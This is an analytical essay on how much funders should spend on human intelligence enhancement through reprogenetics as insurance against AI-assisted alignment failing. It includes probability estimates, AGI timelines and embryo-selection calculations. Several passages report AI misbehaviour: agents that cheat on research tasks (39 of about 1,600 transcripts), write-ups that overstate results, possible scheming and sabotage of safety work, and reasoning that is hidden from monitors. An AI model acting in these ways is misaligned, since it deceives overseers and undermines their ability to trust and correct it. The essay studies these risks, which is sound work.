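# How much to spend on human intelligence enhancement as insurance against failed AI alignment

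## The decision a funder faces

AI alignment means making AI systems follow human intentions and values. Nobody yet knows how to do this for systems much smarter than people, and the leading AI companies plan to have AI itself do a large part of the research. A small group of researchers and donors wants to fund biological ways of making people more intelligent, so that smarter humans could work on the problem if that plan fails. Producing such people would take decades, so a funder has to pay long before anyone can tell whether the world will need them.

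### Why the main plan relies on AI

Alignment researchers want to prevent AI catastrophe, which here means human extinction or a permanent loss of control to misaligned AI. The companies building AI systems say alignment is still unsolved. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

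OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation now uses 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour, and that the company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI speeds up the building of more capable systems, human alignment researchers will fall behind unless AI speeds them up too. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) starts from that concern and examines whether language models could help to align themselves.

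This plan is AI-assisted alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls it a leading proposal and describes how it would work. Developers first build agents that can write code and run experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The agents then help gather evidence that the next, slightly more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and humans hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that the gap in capability between generations stays small enough for each one to help assess the next.

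Some of this already works. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026) describes how the company's model Claude tried to fix ten alignment failures in other models, one at a time. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect benchmark score it closed. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while the methods of six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. These averages somewhat overstate Claude's advantage. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, and Claude's best method beat the best human one by only 20%. A second test was closer to the real plan. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and within 60 hours closed 65% of its safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about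 1,600 research transcripts. The full paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), cautions that every task came with a public benchmark or an automated auditing tool, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble with that kind of research. Nobody can release a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers test proxies, and someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system. Human judgement on such questions is systematically flawed, and agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In most sciences a later experiment exposes the error, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a lab to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

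The same paper mentions two other ways to fail: the agents may be scheming and sabotage the work, or humans and agents together may find no solution and know it. The type of failure matters to anyone funding a backup, because a lab that knows it has no solution can stop, which may give someone else time to try, while a lab that wrongly believes it has succeeded will go ahead without using the backup.

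Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on alignment, are even more pessimistic. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would have to be smart enough to be dangerous, and that no one could check whether its proposed solution was safe.

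Many people who take the risk seriously reject that degree of pessimism. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but finds no good support for Yudkowsky's odds of more than 98%. Kraus (2025) gives his verdict on the book in the title of his review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour on alignment. A funder can want a backup without settling this dispute, simply because AI-assisted alignment might fail. OpenAI concedes that possibility, writing that it cannot assume progress in alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

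### Making people smarter

Enhancement, which many of its supporters call human intelligence amplification, is any biological or neurotechnological intervention that raises people's ability to solve hard problems. The backup plan needs strong enhancement, meaning enough to produce many people at or above the level of today's best scientists. Several methods might achieve this, and some are much more developed than others.

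Clinics already sell embryo selection. They test the embryos from in vitro fertilisation, and the parents choose the one with the best predicted traits to implant. The gain is small. Choosing among five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, according to a 2019 calculation in the journal *Cell* cited by Mother Jones (2026). Embryo editing would change an embryo's DNA directly, but intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants, most of which are poorly understood. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union also prohibit editing for reproduction. A third technology would turn a person's skin or blood cells into stem cells and then into eggs or sperm. Parents could then choose among thousands of embryos, or combine selection with editing.

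All of these belong to reprogenetics, the genetic and reproductive technology that lets parents make choices about their future children's genomes. The remaining routes would act on people already alive. Brain interfaces would connect the brain to a computer, to other brains or to extra tissue. Adult gene editing would alter the DNA in an adult's brain cells.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the most active advocates of strong enhancement, writes in *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026) that he does not see how brain interfaces would greatly amplify intelligence, and that adult gene editing still lacks a good way to deliver the edits to the brain. Editing might also come too late in life, after the developmental periods when many of the relevant genes do their work. He favours reprogenetics because it copies what already occurs in nature. Researchers look for variants associated with high cognitive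 ability and need not understand how the brain uses them. But reprogenetics begins with an embryo, so it would take longer to help than the two approaches he doubts.

### Who proposes it, and why

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle but that today's humans are not close to solving it, more for lack of judgement than of raw cleverness. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who felt sure they were about to make gold and couldn't tell from their own thinking that they were wrong. But a mistake about superintelligence may leave nobody to learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann could notice their own rationalisations and reach the point where the ideas they expect to work do work.

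Advocates of enhancement would rather get the extra intelligence from humans than from machines because, they argue, humans come "pre-aligned". Modestly enhanced people would have the same brain architecture and much the same emotions as everyone else, and other people could follow most of their reasoning. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that smarter people might lower the risk even if they never solved alignment, for instance by designing better treaties, or by advancing science so fast that there was less reason to rush towards superhuman AI.

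They recommend enhancement only after the world has shut down frontier AI development, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that it cannot run alongside that development. The enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work. They also call it very uncertain whether the plan would work, and recommend it as one of several things to try, but they are confident that it deserves more investment than it gets.

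Benson-Tilsen thinks enhancement might arrive in time even if AI development is not paused. He wants a pause, but he thinks confident predictions of imminent human-level AI make little sense with or without one. A mathematician, he spent seven years at MIRI and, according to Mother Jones, concluded that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the alignment problem. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which makes the public and scientific case for reprogenetics. He writes that more brainpower would give humanity a relatively better chance at alignment, "though maybe not a high chance".

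The largest organised grant-making effort in this area is based on a different argument. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, opened a 2026 round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with Benson-Tilsen among those who recommend grants. The fund says it fears that AI could replace the human species entirely. It says enhancement offers humans another way to keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically", and that the world's demand for intelligence is unlikely to fall. The fund does not claim in its announcement that enhanced people would solve alignment. Someone who gives for the fund's reasons is therefore paying for human competitiveness, and might be content with broad, moderate gains that would do little for alignment.

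### A hedge with an early premium

A hedge is a purchase that helps if something else goes wrong. A homeowner with fire insurance pays a small, certain premium in exchange for a payment if the house burns down. In most years there is no fire and the premium buys only security, but that does not make the insurance a mistake.

Fire insurance is an easy hedge, however. The owner pays for one year at a time, can cancel if the house becomes safer, and gets the money soon after a fire. Enhancement is more like planting trees to shelter a farm from the wind. The farmer has to plant them about twenty years before a storm, without knowing whether one will come. If it comes in the fifth year, the trees will be too small to help, and no amount of money spent once the storm is in sight will make them grow in time.

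The hedge helps only in a hedge world, meaning a future in which AI-assisted alignment has failed but catastrophe has not yet come when enhanced researchers are ready to work. They would not be needed if AI-assisted alignment succeeded, and they would arrive too late or never if it failed early and badly. Even in a hedge world, nobody would owe the funder a solution the way an insurer owes a payout. The enhanced people could choose other careers, and those who chose alignment might find it too hard.

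People arguing about enhancement often mix up three questions. One is whether enhancement is good. Supporters cite disease prevention and the general value of human ability, while critics cite the history of eugenics and doubt that companies can deliver what they advertise. A parent or a health ministry could form a view on this without any opinion about AI.

The general case for intelligence does not settle whether enhancement would help alignment. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, applies the reversal test: hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the best one, so more intelligence probably helps. He admits that this is not a proof. Several of his other arguments concern AI risk broadly, such as that a richer society would have less motive to gamble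 on AI. He also grants that the main objection has force, since some of the additional clever people would build more capable AI.

Someone could accept both points and still sensibly give the next dollar to something else, depending on what it would change here and what it could do elsewhere. *Accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, the project's own fundraising page on Manifund, describes the most likely form of failure as "nothing especially useful happens". Timing matters even for donors who care mainly about health. In a discussion of *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, a reader pointed out that many of the diseases in question strike late in life, so children not yet born would benefit only in 50 to 80 years, by which time advanced AI might have transformed medicine. The reply was that the case requires only that donors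 not be very confident that AI will arrive so soon.

### What the funder needs to know

To answer the question about the next dollar, a funder needs estimates of at least five things:

- the probability that a hedge world comes about, with enhanced researchers ready in time;
- the lead time, counted in years from the first grant to the first useful research by enhanced people;
- the gain from speed, or how much sooner the technology arrives because of the grant, given that companies are already developing parts of it;
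- the possible harm, including the chance that enhancement speeds up dangerous AI;
- present spending, because the first million dollars in a neglected field usually does more than the hundredth.

The hazard rate links the probability of AI catastrophe to the lead time. It is the probability that catastrophe comes in a given year if it has not come before. Mother Jones reports that Benson-Tilsen puts the odds of AI turning against humanity at around 20% by 2050. Suppose the hazard rate, *h*, is the same in each of the 24 years from 2026. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *h*)^24, which must equal 80%, so *h* is 1 − 0.8^(1/24), or about 0.93% a year. At 5% a year, the chance of reaching 2050 without a catastrophe would be only 29%, so a hedge that took 24 years to mature would usually come too late.

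A single grant is unlikely to change the probability of catastrophe by whole percentage points, so its benefit is easier to measure in basis points, which are hundredths of a percentage point. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $50 million programme lowered the probability of AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.95%. That is a reduction of five basis points at $10 million each, which the funder could compare with the cost per basis point of other safety work. One basis point is a 1 in 10,000 chance, so if the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, lowering its probability by one basis point saves 800,000 lives in expectation.

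## Estimating the chance that the hedge is needed and arrives in time

Enhancement prevents an AI catastrophe only if four things all happen. AI-assisted alignment fails, the world gets through the lead time without a catastrophe, strong enhancement works, and the enhanced researchers then prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have come. The probability of all four is a product in which each factor takes everything before it as given (the bar means "given that"):

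P(payoff) = P(failure) × P(time | failure) × P(enhancement | failure, time) × P(difference | failure, time, enhancement)

The first three factors together give the probability of a hedge world. To estimate them, suppose enhanced researchers would be ready in 2056, after about ten years to develop the technology and twenty for the children to grow up. Failure means that by then AI-assisted alignment has produced no method people can rely on for systems much smarter than themselves, whether or not a catastrophe has followed.

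### Why separate estimates mislead

A funder who multiplies one expert's probability that AI-assisted alignment will fail by another's probability that the world reaches 2056 without an AI catastrophe will probably overestimate the chance that the hedge is needed and arrives in time. The second probability includes futures in which alignment succeeds, where survival is more likely.

The speed of AI progress can make the error worse. Fast progress gives labs less time to check each generation of AI before they build the next, so failure becomes more likely. It also shortens the time between a failure and a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that fast and slow progress are equally likely. AI-assisted alignment fails in 80% of the fast futures and 20% of the slow ones. After a failure, the world still reaches 2056 without catastrophe in 10% of the fast futures and 80% of the slow ones.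 Out of 100 futures:

| | Fast AI progress | Slow AI progress | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment succeeds | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Alignment fails, catastrophe before 2056 | 36 | 2 | 38 |
| Alignment fails, no catastrophe by 2056 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Alignment fails in 50 of these 100 futures, and 12 of those 50 (24%) reach 2056 without a catastrophe. The chance that alignment fails and the hedge has enough time is therefore 12%. Multiplying the 50% chance of failure by the 62% overall chance of reaching 2056 without a catastrophe would give 31%, which is too high because futures in which alignment fails are less likely to reach 2056 safely.

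Alignment failure could instead be more likely when AI progress is slow. AI might fail at alignment research because it is weak at research in general, which would also make it slow to build more capable AI. If the two failure rates are swapped, so that alignment fails in 20% of the fast futures and 80% of the slow ones, half of all futures still contain a failure. But 33 of the 100 now have both a failure and enough time for the hedge, nearly three times as many as before. So a funder needs a view on why AI assistance would fail, as well as how likely it is to fail.

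### When advanced AI might arrive

Two founders of Google DeepMind expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). Demis Hassabis uses a more demanding definition, the full range of human cognitive abilities, and expects AGI within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). If they are right, the first enhanced researchers would arrive about 27 years after the first AGI.

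Benson-Tilsen's own posts give much later dates. In 2023 he put the chance of AGI in the following 10 to 15 years at 3% to 10%. In a later exchange he said around 20% by 2045. He has since said that his median falls after 2035, that his views have changed little, and that his figures assume no pause in AI research. The 20% by 2050 that Mother Jones attributes to him is close to these numbers, though it refers to AI turning against humanity, not AGI itself. He sees the two as nearly the same event because he expects AGI to kill everyone if it arrives before someone solves alignment.

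Benson-Tilsen also means more by AGI than Legg does. His *FAQ* (2026) responds to the objection that AGI will come too soon for reprogenetics to help. It defines AGI as a system with enough fluid intelligence to improve itself and probably take over the world soon afterwards. Legg's 2028 and Benson-Tilsen's 2045 could therefore both be right. Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is "almost totally useless" if AGI in this stronger sense comes within 15 years. He objects only to great confidence that it will, such as a probability above 80%.

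Other forecasts lie between these. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, gives AGI a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. In February 2026, 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in existential risk gave dates for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median was 2033. The philosopher Toby Ord told Robert Wiblin in 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away, and recommended a portfolio of work that makes sense whether it comes next year or after 2040.

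These numbers are less reliable than they look. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a published debate with Benson-Tilsen, the researcher Abram Demski admits that his median timeline has moved between decades and single-digit years depending on whom he talked to last. At the time of the debate, he saw about a 50% chance of an AI capable of rapid, unbounded self-improvement by 2029.

Whether the hedge arrives in time depends on when a catastrophe happens, which could be long after AGI or never. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated a roughly 35% chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years. If the annual risk were constant, it would be 4.2%, and the world would have a 27% chance of reaching 2056 without a takeover. The figure reported for Benson-Tilsen implies a 76% chance.

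But both percentages may need adjusting to give the chance of having enough time if alignment fails. Benson-Tilsen's 76% needs little adjustment, because he has so little hope for ordinary alignment research that he nearly assumes failure. Someone who expects alignment to succeed fairly often should adjust much more, since alignment would have succeeded in many of the futures where humanity survives to 2056.

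The hazard is also unlikely to stay constant. It might peak when AI systems first become able to take over, then fall if people survive that point, or the dangerous period might last much longer. A reader of the *FAQ* argues that by about 2031 language models may be able to set their own training tasks and build their successors without human help, but that they would still have to build a new model each time they needed to learn a deep new skill. Such AI could eventually work out anything, but slowly, and humans might still be the first to find the insight that makes self-improvement fast. Legg's forecast would then come true, and the hedge might still have years to mature.

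### The argument that AI lacks original ideas

Benson-Tilsen bases his long timelines on what he thinks AI cannot do. His *FAQ* argues that today's models got most of their abilities by imitating huge amounts of human work, and that they have stored the products of human intelligence without much of the fluid intelligence that created them. He says that models need far more data than people to learn something, and that they are poor at forming good new concepts. In the debate with Demski, he describes the second weakness in terms of "originary" ideas, which a mind reaches for itself instead of copying. A child who works out for herself what a chair is has an originary idea, even though many people had it before her.

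The evidence from mathematics still fitted this in May 2026, when OpenAI announced what was then its most impressive result. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's work in mathematics, as saying that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It had applied known tools extremely well where nobody had used them.

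Five months later that description no longer held. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, said the AI had invented a completely new construction. In November an Anthropic researcher, Levent Alpöge, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a stronger form of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The formal proof runs to 17.4 million lines of code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

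Experts were surprised that some of the results were possible at all. OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers, is exactly 9/4. Aaronson writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected proving the exponent is higher than 2 to be much easier than separating P from NP, the central open question of theoretical computer science. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". According to Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

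This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only reuse what humans have shown it. However, Benson-Tilsen had expected AI to do impressive things on problems that mostly require manipulating known ideas, and had said that outsiders can't easily tell which problems those are. He had also said he would think the end was much closer if a model produced new concepts as good as a human scientist's, and as fast, in a field that needed them. The autumn results come close to that, but whether they meet it depends partly on whether mathematicians take up the new ideas, and in early October hardly anyone had understood the proofs. The network algorithm is better evidence, since three experts understood it well enough to simplify it.

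Human expertise might also have played a larger part than the prompts suggest. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that generic prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing problems, training the model and checking its answers. It quotes Anthropic's account of one result on the Riemann hypothesis, in which a staff member who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematics to the model.

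None of these proofs shows that models learn from as few examples as people do, so the argument about data still stands. Demski replies that models may not need to. AI could remain worse than people at many things and still become good enough at AI research to speed it up, then find ways around its own weaknesses. AI developers can also try again after each failure, so they don't need a complete theory of intelligence in advance.

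The autumn results should move a funder towards shorter timelines than the *FAQ* defends. They also make it more likely that AI will have the ideas alignment research needs. Both changes reduce the chance that the hedge is needed and arrives in time. But alignment researchers have no tool that can confirm a system is safe the way a proof checker can confirm a theorem that nobody understands.

### Whether AI could do the research, and whether anyone could trust it

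AI-assisted alignment can fail because the AI cannot solve the problem, or because people cannot trust its answer. If the AI is too weak to solve it, there is more time for the hedge to arrive. If the AI is strong but untrustworthy, there is little time unless people stop building it.

In 2026, AI was far behind good human researchers on a problem that resembles real research more than a benchmark does. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method. Anthropic's automated researchers did much better on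 alignment failures that came with a clear score.

Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results. It could check them because it is possible to measure whether a training method improves a model, but there is no such check for claims about the safety of future systems.

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the part of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR thought this was probably true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

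Oversight may become harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. Reading that reasoning has been one of the main ways to check what a model is doing, and the institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

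If AI is safe today mainly because it is weak, that safety will not last long. In mathematics, AI went from skilful use of known tools to new constructions in five months. Trust shows no sign of improving nearly as fast. Over the next thirty years, a failure of trust therefore seems more likely than a lasting lack of ability, and the 12 futures in 100 are a better guide than the 33. The hedge's chances could be better than this if AI continues to struggle with research that has no clear score, because that would hold back both alignment and the development of more dangerous systems.

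No published estimate measures the chance that AI-assisted alignment fails in the sense needed here. The 59 summit attendees gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, but that figure covers every cause, and most attendees already worked on such risks. Estimates of catastrophe also exclude cases where alignment fails but people notice in time and stop, which is what happens in a hedge world. The chance of failure should therefore be higher than the chance of AI catastrophe. A 50% chance of failure seems reasonable for someone whose risk estimate is near the middle of the published range.

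### The chance of a long pause

If AI is close to being dangerous, the hedge can only arrive in time if people stop or greatly slow its development. Suppose, for example, that after a failure the world has a 5% chance of reaching 2056 without a pause and an 80% chance with a long one. If the chance of a long pause is 25%, the overall chance is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 24%. About five-sixths of that comes from the scenario with a long pause.

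Many people argue for a pause, but they rarely say how likely it is. Ord recommends a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the United States and China, but doesn't estimate the chance of either. Benson-Tilsen calls work towards a pause a top priority and gives no odds either. In his *FAQ*, he doubts that a ban could stop every kind of AGI research, and compares a pause without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. In a comment on Manifund, he gives "substantial probability" to a different way of gaining time, in which nobody manages to slow AI down but AGI turns out to be hard to build.

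The best quantitative evidence concerns a much smaller step than an international halt. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small because rivals carry on and Anthropic's own smaller experiments continue. The estimate can't be scaled up to an international halt, which would work quite differently, but it shows that the voluntary measures of 2026 fall far short of providing the decades that enhancement needs.

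A pause is also more likely after a failure that people notice, such as AI sabotaging safety research, than after one that a mistaken safety assessment hides. A funder should therefore estimate the chance of a long pause given that alignment has failed, counting only failures that people notice. The one-in-four chance above is a fairly optimistic guess.

### Whether enhancement works, and what enhanced people would change

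The next factor is the probability that strong enhancement works, given that the world still has time. On Manifund, Benson-Tilsen thinks strong reprogenetics is unlikely to remain infeasible for the next 5 to 20 years, because the core technologies do not look extremely difficult and there are several ways to achieve it. His *FAQ* adds that the genetic data are probably good enough already, and that the remaining work is in stem cell biology.

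Critics doubt that small genetic effects will add up. One reader of the *FAQ* objects that geneticists have only measured small, local effects, and that combining many of them may have side effects that would take decades to measure. Sophie von Stumm, a psychologist at the University of York, told Mother Jones that selecting embryos to get clever children is currently "pretty impossible". She meant choosing among a few embryos, so her remark is weaker evidence about the stronger methods. Fast AI progress might speed up the biological research, but the children would take just as long to grow up.

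There is one explicit guess for the last factor. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to the Berkeley Genomics Project, wrote on Manifund in 2025 that he expected roughly a 50% reduction in existential risk if the project succeeds in making sufficiently smart people and they come of age before humanity has "lost the future to AI". He does not derive this figure from a model, and he says he relies heavily on others for the technical picture. He also expects AGI sooner than Benson-Tilsen does.

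Kennedy's figure means that enhancement would halve whatever risk remains, not that enhanced people would have an even chance of solving alignment. If hedge worlds would otherwise have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe after 2056, enhancement would cut that chance to 25%, and so would prevent catastrophe in 25% of hedge worlds.

He did not assume that AI-assisted alignment had already failed, either. If it has failed after thirty years, the problem is probably harder than people expected, including for enhanced researchers, which is a reason to go below 50%. But if it failed because people couldn't trust the AI's work, clever and trustworthy people who could check that work would be what was missing. Enhanced researchers might also lower the risk without solving alignment.

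Kennedy is unsure that the enhanced people would help. He thinks most of those interested in the technology would want children only slightly smarter than anyone who has ever lived, and he approves of that caution because genetic predictions probably break down beyond the known range. But people that smart might still not recognise the danger from AI unprompted, and some might work on AI capabilities instead of safety. He would also like to screen out unusual cruelty or a domineering character, but as far as he knows, predictors of personality are poor. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom and philosophical insight to be harder to enhance than intelligence, but he thinks that if enough parents use the technology, some of the children will happen to have those qualities too.

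### Three illustrative estimates

The figures below are illustrative. Each one takes the figures above it as given.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted alignment fails | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| No catastrophe before 2056 | 5% | 24% | 75% |
| Strong enhancement works | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| **Probability of a hedge world** | **0.3%** | **6%** | **42%** |
| Enhanced researchers make the difference | 10% | 25% | 40% |
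| **Probability that the hedge pays off** | **0.03%** | **1.5%** | **17%** |

The low estimate is for someone who expects AI-assisted alignment to work and thinks that catastrophe will come quickly if it fails. The middle estimate uses the 24% chance of having time and applies Kennedy's halving to a remaining risk of 50%. The high estimate uses Benson-Tilsen's timelines and applies the same halving to a remaining risk of 80%.

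The three results are 3, 150 and about 1,700 basis points. They measure the benefit of having strong enhancement in 2056 compared with never having it. A single grant would buy only a small part of that benefit, by speeding up the technology's arrival or making it more likely to arrive at all.

Much of the disagreement is about how much time there will be. The chance of reaching 2056 after a failure is 15 times higher in the high column than in the low column, while no other input differs by more than a factor of four. A funder who accepts the middle figures for everything else, but expects AGI by 2028 and doubts that anyone will stop, might put that chance at 5%. The benefit would then fall from 150 basis points to about 31.

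## How long enhancement takes, from first grant to working researcher

The estimates above put the first enhanced researchers in 2056, allowing ten years to develop the technology and twenty for the children to grow up. The twenty years are hard to shorten, and the ten years for development are a guess about cell biology that may be too low. Most plans for large gains in intelligence depend on making mature human eggs or sperm from skin or blood cells, which nobody has yet done.

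### What parents can buy today

Companies that test embryos for intelligence use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait. A typical IVF cycle gives the parents about five embryos to choose from, according to *Superbabies*, an essay on stronger methods. If they implant the embryo with the highest score, the expected gain in IQ points is

15 × E(n) × √(R² / 2)

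The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. E(n) is how far the best of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations, and is 1.16 for five embryos. R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the score predicts. It is divided by two because the variance of polygenic scores among siblings is about half that in the population.

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* cites a score that explains just over 12% of the variance. For five embryos that gives 15 × 1.16 × √0.06, or about 4.3 points. Other inputs give these gains:

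| Embryos | Score explains 4% | Score explains 12% | Score explains 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.9 | 19.7 |

Published estimates differ mainly because they assume different polygenic scores. The 2.5 points from the 2019 calculation in *Cell* match a score that explains about 4% of the variance. A simulation in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical essay, gives about 6 points for the best of ten embryos. Gwern's *Embryo selection* puts the upper limit for ten embryos at 9 points, assuming a score could capture all 33% of the variance that common genetic variants explain.

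According to the critical essay, one person's scores on two IQ tests taken a month apart differ by 8 points on average, which is more than the gain from choosing among ten embryos. Parents could therefore never tell whether the selection had worked, but this matters less to a funder, because over many children the test error averages out and the gain remains.

The true gain is probably smaller than the formula gives. Part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from upbringing, since parents with high scores also tend to provide homes that help their children do well, but a couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that companies therefore need to test their scores on pairs of siblings. If a quarter of the predicted effect disappeared in such a test, the gain would fall from 4.3 points to 3.2. The best embryo may also fail to implant.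 *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reports that professional societies have warned that this kind of screening is not ready for clinics.

None of this comes near strong enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's target is many people with IQs seven standard deviations, or 105 points, above the mean. Even selecting the best of a thousand embryos with today's polygenic score would add only about 12 points, because each extra embryo is less likely to beat the best one so far.

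### Methods for large gains

Selection could achieve much more if it were repeated. In 2013 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom proposed iterated embryo selection, in which technicians would choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine those with cells from other chosen embryos, and choose again. Each round would complete a generation of breeding without waiting for anyone to grow up. In *Meiosis is all you need*, metacelsus suggests a faster version without embryos. Cells in a dish would go through meiosis, the division that shuffles a person's two sets of chromosomes and passes on one. Technicians would test the resulting cells, fuse the best ones and repeat.

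Benson-Tilsen calculates that this could provide ten standard deviations of selection on the score in a few months for roughly $100,000. With today's score, he expects that to raise IQ by at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. That is less than half of his target, but it would still produce many exceptional people. If 1,000 such children from many ordinary families averaged 150 and varied about as much as other people do, about 250 would score above 160, compared with about one person in 30,000 in the general population.

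The calculation assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far outside the usual range. Beren, an AI researcher who is sceptical of the whole plan, objects that geneticists have almost no data to check this, because very few people have such extreme genomes. Benson-Tilsen considers the prediction problem solved well enough. Larger genetic studies can continue while the cell biology advances, so prediction need not add years to the timeline. But if the scores fail at the extremes, nobody will know until the first children are old enough to take tests.

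Technicians could also choose whole chromosomes. A person inherits 23 from each parent, and a lab that could pick good copies and put them into one cell would need fewer rounds of selection. *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (Petris, 2025) describes part of this technique. The researchers moved a human chromosome into a cell where they could work on it, then used it to replace the matching chromosome in another human cell, with little genetic damage. Benson-Tilsen's post *Chromosome selection* (2022) discusses a cruder method that already looked feasible then. It starts with a cell that has 92 chromosomes, twice the usual number, and lets the cell pass on a random half. Repeating this and keeping the best results works like breeding, except that each round produces a cell with two full sets of chromosomes instead of an egg or sperm.

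Editing would have to change the DNA in many places without damaging the rest. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, says editing at many sites "may be quite a few years away" (SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*).

All these methods produce a cell with the right DNA, but that cell still has to become a baby. Eggs and sperm carry chemical marks, called the epigenetic state, that control which genes are active, and an embryo with the wrong marks will not develop normally. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring the correct marks the main bottleneck. The most direct solution is to copy the way the body makes eggs and sperm, as researchers on in vitro gametogenesis are trying to do.

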